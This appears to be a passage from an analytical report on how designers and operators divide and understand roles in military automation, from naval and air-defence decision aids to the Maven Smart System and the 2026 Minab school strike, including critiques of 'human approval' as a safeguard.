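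5. For each arrangement worth supporting, work out what each party must be able to see, predict and direct.

Suppose a robot can steer around obstacles but is unreliable at judging whether it can drive through one. It rates yellow, and a person who can judge from a picture also rates yellow as a supporter. The person has to see the obstacle, so the robot must send an image. The person also has to be able to rely on the robot to ask before it proceeds, and the answer has to affect where the robot goes. If designers leave out any of these, the person is responsible for helping but cannot help.

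Designers then build the displays and controls and go through the table again, because a new feature can change what people need elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues saw this with a simulated humanoid robot that had to pick up a hose. They automated the grasp by recording a successful attempt and playing it back, but the playback failed repeatedly. The robot could not detect whether it was holding the hose, and the operator no longer had a chance to check. The team first let the operator step through the recording, and later change, repeat or skip individual steps.

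They also kept a manual control for individual joints, although operators used an easier control for 99 per cent of arm commands. Three of the five runs at the hose task would have failed without the manual control. A designer who judged controls by how often people used them would probably have removed it.

### Naming the division of work

Team design patterns are reusable templates for dividing work between people and machines. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) presents patterns for naval officers supervising several uncrewed boats. It divides each decision into four stages: observing, orienting (interpreting the observations), deciding and acting.

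Two naval experts tried displays based on two patterns. In one, the software proposed tasks for a person to choose from. In the other, a person set goals and the software chose and carried out the tasks, and the person could intervene once the tasks had begun. Neither pattern suited every situation, so the researchers combined them. In the combined pattern, software ranks possible actions and does most of the observing and interpreting. Routine manoeuvres go ahead automatically, but safety-critical actions need a person's approval. Two more experts assessed this version.

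The word "approval" is ambiguous. The combined pattern specifies that the system carries out a safety-critical action only after a person approves it, but the detailed design for "human-approved execution" also lets the action go ahead when a visible countdown ends. A designer might defend the name by saying that the operator saw the countdown and let it run. An operator who reads "human-approved" will probably assume that the system won't act if they do nothing, so the two have different engagement modes in mind.

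Van Tuijn and colleagues say one drawback of mixing levels of automation is confusion about who is in control, and they want the display to show the current mode explicitly. That helps only if the operator can tell from the mode's name what happens when they don't respond. The design is still a concept, so changing the name would be easy.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, use the same four stages to look for misunderstandings. They draw one decision loop for the person and another for the machine, then mark every point where information passes between them. At each point, the analyst asks whether the person plans to use the output as its designer intended, and how the output might fail, for instance by changing too often or by not showing how uncertain it is.

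One invented example is an aid that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. A controller who cannot understand the recommendation in time may learn to ignore the aid (disuse) or may accept its answer without understanding it (misuse). The same fault, such as a landing order that keeps changing after small changes in the data, can lead to either. Training controllers to trust the aid more would reduce disuse but might increase misuse, so fixing the fault makes more sense.

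Asking what the designer intended is the right way to find a mismatch. But an analyst who answers for the operator is guessing, and so is an operator who answers for the designer.

### An invented role record

One way round this is for each side to answer the same questions separately. The example below is invented. It is a role record for an air-defence battery whose software classifies radar tracks, and whose crew has 60 seconds to launch after a track turns hostile. The battery uses management by consent. A designer has filled in the record:

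| | Query the track by IFF | Classify the track | Approve a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Software | Software | Fire-control operator |
| Who checks? | Identification operator, using a known friendly aircraft every hour | Identification operator, for every hostile label | Battery commander |
| Time available | 5 seconds, before classification | 40 seconds to check the label | 20 seconds |
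| Information needed | The reply and the time of the last successful test | The flight schedule and a call to battalion | The label and the result of the check |
| If IFF fails | The screen shows "IFF down" | Software labels silent tracks "unknown" | Nobody approves a launch until battalion confirms the target |
| Who may change the setting? | Battery commander | Nobody during a watch | Battalion commander, who informs every console |

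An identification operator who has not seen these answers fills in a blank copy. The two agree about who approves a launch, but not about classification:

| Question about the hostile label | Designer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks it? | The identification operator | The software, before the label appears |
| What information does the check need? | The flight schedule and a call to battalion | Nothing beyond the label |
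| What happens if IFF fails? | Silent tracks become "unknown" | Silent tracks still turn hostile |
| Who may change the setting? | Nobody during a watch | The operator, if there are too many alarms |

Both would have said yes if asked only whether a person approves every launch. The record shows that nobody is checking the label and that operators have been adjusting the classifier, so the error rates the designer measured may no longer apply.

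If an operator and a designer describe different outcomes after an identification friend or foe (IFF) failure, they disagree about a fact, and they can settle it by switching off IFF in a simulator. Neither should be presumed right, because the operator may have noticed a fault that the designer missed.

The times matter even when everyone agrees. Suppose a second operator gives the same answers as the designer but adds that a call to battalion takes 90 seconds on a busy evening. The check then cannot be done in the 40 seconds available, so the designers would have to provide a faster source of information or make the classifier more cautious.

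Several operators and someone from the commissioning service should fill in the record, since a single operator may be unusual. They should describe actions rather than just write "confirm identity", which could mean anything from calling battalion to glancing at the label.

*Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* proposes similar working agreements between the crew and the machine on board, which set lower and upper limits on the automation. If software can change the division of work by itself, the record also has to include the rule it follows. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* explains why that rule is difficult to write. Workload rises when there is more to do, but also when a tired crew can do less, and software that only counts tracks would miss the tiredness.

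### When the crew changes the job

One objection to written allocations is that they go out of date as crews find short cuts, lose people or work around faults. The manual on board USS John S. McCain was badly out of date. In 2003, Patriot units gave the word "ready" a new meaning within days, which the designers could not have documented in advance. An old record may do harm if a new operator trusts it more than colleagues who know how the crew actually works.

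McDermott and colleagues accept that automation will change how operators work, and want designers to treat a design as a hypothesis to test. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), which draws on interviews with British defence practitioners, also predicts that AI will reshape command posts and the way forces operate.

Supporters of written allocations can reply that designers and operators should redo them after every change to the software or doctrine. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a compatible practice, in which units that use AI decision aids are certified regularly and share measures of their performance with data scientists and testers. Designers would then hear about changes in the field, which they often don't now.

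The reply works best if "doctrine" includes local orders. The order to keep Patriot launchers on standby would then have prompted somebody to ask what would happen if a launcher returned to ready in automatic mode. Asking that takes about a minute, even during a war. But habits can also drift without an order or software update, so crews would need retests at fixed intervals.

A unit that updates its software as often as Kessel Run could hardly repeat the whole exercise for each release. Retesting only the changed tasks could miss problems, because a change to one task can remove a check on another, as the failed attempts to automate the robot's grasp show. A reasonable compromise might be a short comparison of records after each release, and a full simulator exercise after any change to who acts, who checks or how long they have.

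The simulator matters because people do not always do what they know is their job, as Skitka's experiments showed.

### Which methods have been tested on performance

The best performance result comes from a study of software that changes its share of the work. In *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx (2010) tested the software with eight naval officers in a realistic command environment and reported an overall efficiency gain of 60 per cent with no negative side effects. This is encouraging for designers who worry that a changing allocation will confuse the crew, although a test with eight officers could easily miss a rare but dangerous confusion. The study did not test a method for getting designers and operators to agree on roles.

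Some evidence for interdependence analysis comes from the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran for simulated rescue robots. Johnson and colleagues were on a team that used the method and placed first of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. In the hose task, 8 of the team's 50 automated sequences failed, and the operator recovered from all eight.

The method probably helped, but the teams also differed in skill and software, and no team built the same robot system with and without the analysis. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. Their operator was also part of the team and could ask the designers what a control did, which a crew in service usually can't do.

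The other methods rest on expert opinion or worked examples. Four people in total assessed Van Tuijn's patterns, and Cook and Smallman's future allocation came from 13 people imagining a job none of them had done. Larwood and colleagues illustrated their paired loops with a fictional airport. In the evaluation in MITRE's guide, users rate a system high, medium or low on each theme, but the evaluation does not measure what they achieve with the system.

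Expert opinion is a good way to find disagreements about roles, but it doesn't reliably show whether resolving them prevents mistakes. For example, most experts would probably have approved of Skitka's "Verify" prompts, which were ineffective.

To test the role record fairly, researchers would give two groups of crews the same classifier. One group would compare records with the designers, while the other spent the same amount of time on ordinary training. The researchers would then switch off IFF in a simulator without warning and count the friendly aircraft each group engaged.

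## Field reports on AI aids for targeting and command

Armed forces also use decision aids to choose targets on the ground, but outsiders can't test those aids in a simulator. The public learns about them from officials, contractors, reporters and critics. Much of this information concerns one American system, the Maven Smart System, and one strike in the 2026 war with Iran.

### What the Maven Smart System does

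The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, and Google designed software for it to help analysts search huge amounts of video. Democracy Now! reports that Google pulled out after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, and the data company Palantir took over. In February 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths in war, says this was the first time the US military had publicly acknowledged such use in individual strikes.

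Maven now works on much more than video. *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War, Speeding 'Kill Chain'* (International Business Times) reports that it combines satellite images, intercepted communications and other intelligence, classifies possible targets, and suggests which weapons to use and in what order. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify its top-priority targets. In Parasuraman's four-stage model, Maven automates much of the analysis and part of the selection, and people make the final decision.

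Operators can also question the system in plain language, using Anthropic's language model Claude. Reports differ on how much Claude did in the war. The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One (2026) describes it as one part of a larger system, and Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that it probably wasn't the main driver of target selection.

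The difference affects what operators have to check. If an analyst asks Claude to summarise the file on a site, someone should compare the summary with the file. If Claude proposes the site as a target, someone should also check whether the file is still accurate. None of these accounts shows which of these tasks Claude did for any particular target.

The people involved also describe the checking differently. Bloomberg's reporting contains the views of Pentagon officials, which The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) summarises, and a statement from Palantir, which Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, quotes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* draws on interviews with former military leaders. Together they give this picture:

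| What needs checking | Who checks it | Whose account this is |
|---|---|---|
| The intelligence record of what a site is | Someone other than Palantir | Palantir |
| Whether that record is out of date | Maven, or so some Central Command staff expected | Officials involved in an internal review |
| Whether the site belongs on the target list | Military lawyers, among others | Former military leaders |
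| Whether to strike | Human commanders | Pentagon officials |

Everyone who mentions the final decision says a person makes it. The Ukrainian drone makers that Military Times interviewed, for example, said they always leave the final strike decision to the operator. But if Palantir and the Central Command staff each thought the other was responsible for noticing an outdated record, nobody may have been checking for one.

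### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

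*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has investigated the incident but had not released its findings as of 26 November. The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The UN mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to call the attack an American war crime, and that leaving the database out of date "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department dismissed the UN report as not credible.

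The faulty data is the best-established part of the story. In March, the New York Times (2026), citing people briefed on the preliminary findings, reported that officers at Central Command had set the missiles' coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of the Iranian base next door. A wall seems to have fully separated the two by 2017, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times reported the analyst's note, although they may have had the same sources.

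The software's role is less certain. In March, anonymous officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, according to Gizmodo. Semafor's interviews supported this view, since the compound had probably been on a target list that the military had compiled over decades. By September, officials involved in the internal review were telling Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes their account that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day.

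The March and September accounts are compatible, because Maven could have passed on an old mistake without creating it. Neither account supports Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI for the strike. His own article lists overreliance on AI as one of three failures, alongside old intelligence and staff cuts.

Most of what reporters have established about human checking concerns those cuts. Erfan writes that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that none of the Pentagon's civilian-harm officials reviewed the site before the strike. The public does not know who did review it, how long they had or what they looked at. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had not carried out its standard intelligence review of the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says the review was delayed, while Crust News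 says nobody had ordered it.

### Who was supposed to notice the old record

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both statements are accurate, designers and operators had different beliefs about who was checking the intelligence. Few of the other cases have such direct evidence of what both sides believed.

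This evidence is thin. Palantir made its statement after the strike, when it had a strong interest in denying responsibility, and its salespeople or trainers may have led customers to expect the duty it disclaimed. The staff who used the software also had an interest in saying they had relied on it. The officials did not say how many people held this expectation, or whether any of them handled the Minab target. The company's contract and the staff's training material would be better evidence than either side's recollection, but neither is public. No source establishes that the misunderstanding caused the strike.

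The strike might not have gone ahead if everyone had known that Maven would not flag an old record. Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, the staff had a good independent source of information, since a recent satellite image could have shown them a school. The campaign's schedule hurried them, but in principle they had more time than the Patriot crews, because a building doesn't move and the Pentagon could have rechecked it at any point in the previous nine years.

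But that schedule might have prevented a check even if everyone had known that one was needed. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If comparing a target's file with a recent image takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. Ten specialists starting before the war could finish in a little over a week, but one would need about three months. Understanding the role correctly would have helped only if commanders had also found more people to do the checks, started them earlier or struck fewer targets at first.

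More reviewers might not have helped either if they had worked from the same database, because they could all have made the same error, as in the formal models. A lawyer who reads that a site is a Revolutionary Guard facility can only judge whether attacking such a facility would be lawful, not whether the record is correct.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The command has also tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven now does part of the job that some staff reportedly thought it already did, though the changes don't prove that it was responsible for such checks in February.

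Maven still cannot correct the main intelligence databases, and officials say it does not remove targets, so a person has to act on every flag. This new division of work leaves the meaning of a missing flag unclear, and staff may come to treat an unflagged target as one the software has cleared. Students in Skitka's study made this kind of mistake when they missed events that their aid had failed to announce.

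### What the speed is for

Commanders want these aids mainly for their speed. Cooper said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Work on target lists took minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts, and the campaign hit 13,000 targets in its first month. Identifying an enemy missile launcher an hour earlier may save the people it would have killed, so slow checking can also lead to deaths.

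Another argument for AI aids is that they relieve staff of work. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, hopes that people who hand technical detail to a machine will have more time for harder questions, such as whether a strike complies with the law. She also points out that more human control is not always safer. On American aircraft carriers, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies the launch better and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

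The accounts of the Iran war suggest that commanders used much of the time the software saved to hit more targets. Bloomberg's sources said that staff had far less time to finalise each target than in past conflicts. Commanders presumably chose this, since the same software could have supported a slower campaign with more checking. Any designers who expected Maven to give analysts more time for careful review would have misunderstood how the service intended to use it.

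Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors if it simply copied existing military tasks. If one target in a thousand has an outdated label, a force that strikes 13,000 targets in a month without further checks will hit 13 such sites. An aid that caught half of the outdated labels would cut this to six or seven, but the force would do as much harm as before if it used the aid to strike twice as many targets.

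Lewis also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. If that is true of Maven, the lack of such features began with the officials who wrote its requirements.

It isn't clear whether Maven has made mistaken strikes more or less common. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old, and they measure recognition of objects in images, which is not what went wrong at Minab.

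In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians in 2021. Those cases show that the military could make terrible mistakes before it had today's Maven, but not how often it made them. A fair comparison would need error rates for similar strikes planned with and without the system, but the military keeps its target lists secret.

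Counting targets is also a poor measure of success. Cooper reportedly told Washington in July that his forces had struck most of the targets on their list, yet the war continued. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". An aid can work as its designers intended and still do little to help its operators achieve their goals.

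### What "a human approves" leaves out

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of House members, that human approval might not be enough to secure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The five witnesses listed in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) included representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing showed little about how either would answer.

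Feldstein, one of the five, later told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on a target. He added that a small flaw in the machine's design can have large effects because the machine does so much of the work of combining that intelligence.

The retired general David Petraeus, by contrast, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. He and the witnesses could all be right. One officer who approves targets might have a day to review each one, a recent satellite image and the authority to remove a site from the list. Another might have 90 seconds, see only the label the software used, and need a superior's permission to delay. Both approve targets, but the second can do almost nothing about an outdated record. A designer who pictures the first officer and a service that employs the second may each honestly say that a human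 approves every strike.

The phrase therefore refers to a person without specifying what that person does. Patriot's requirement for "positive human control" had the same weakness. In one of the 2003 shootdowns, the operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny", according to a report quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

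Mikey Dickerson, who founded the US government's digital service, argues in Military Times that a job consisting only of approval is a design failure. His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. It often stopped with an unexplained error message, and operators pressed P to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day. When real faults occurred, they pressed P as usual. The machine caused six overdoses, three of them fatal. The operators had full authority to stop treatment, but they could not tell from the messages which faults were dangerous.

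People also need the authority to act on the information they have. The analyst who spotted the school in 2019 apparently had time to look and reached the right conclusion, but there was no way to get that conclusion into the database that target planners used.

British targeting doctrine is more specific about roles. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that a legal adviser answers "could we strike it in compliance with international law", while a policy adviser answers "should we?" A lawful strike may still alienate a country whose help is needed to end the war, and no fixed rule can settle whether it is worthwhile. Naming each adviser's question makes it much easier to ask whether they have the time and information to answer it. At Minab, this would not have been enough unless someone also had to check whether the target still matched its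 file.

### Control, judgement or command

Governments have mostly tried to settle human roles with a general phrase, but two governments could endorse the same phrase and run their targeting in opposite ways. For years, people debating autonomous weapons used "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. The UN's expert group on such weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Kahn defends the American wording because it covers every kind of system, including those that people should not control directly. But it does not specify who decides what is appropriate, how long that person has, or whether they may refuse.

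Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing control with command. They think "control" suggests a person managing a machine's every action, which becomes impractical as machines grow more autonomous and one person directs more of them. Their model is mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the limits, and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve it. They list four functions of mission command:

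- establishing intent
- determining roles, responsibilities and relationships
- establishing rules and constraints
- monitoring progress

This is an improvement in one respect, because it makes allocating roles part of the commander's job instead of leaving it to the equipment's defaults. People would also exercise judgement earlier, before the pace of a campaign makes careful review impossible. A fixed target such as the compound at Minab is easiest to check at that stage.

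However, mission command relies on subordinates who understand what the commander wants and notice when an order no longer fits the facts. Hepworth and colleagues rate machines as only partly able to meet several of its principles. A good staff officer who saw a football pitch on an image of a naval base would probably ask about it unprompted. Software flags such a discrepancy only if its designers built it to, and the February version of Maven apparently did not flag this one. A commander who trusts software like a capable subordinate could check it less than one who tries to control it. The proposal also rests on argument and an invented scenario, and Hepworth and colleagues have not tested whether commanders who follow it make fewer mistakes.

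Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements should stay human, before they fully build these systems into their targeting. He does not think Western militaries can work at machine speed with their present form of oversight, so he wants them to redesign that oversight. Acting early makes sense because changing a role is easier before a service has bought the software, cut the staff and written the doctrine. But an early agreement may be wrong about what the software will be good at, as parts of Fitts's 1951 list were, and allies would then have to revise it.

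An agreement that only reserved "approval" for people would not help the two imagined officers. It would also have to state how long the person has for each judgement, what information they see that the software has not already used, and what happens when they say no. Allies may find those details much harder to agree on than the principle, because they differ in staff numbers, intelligence and rules for sharing it.
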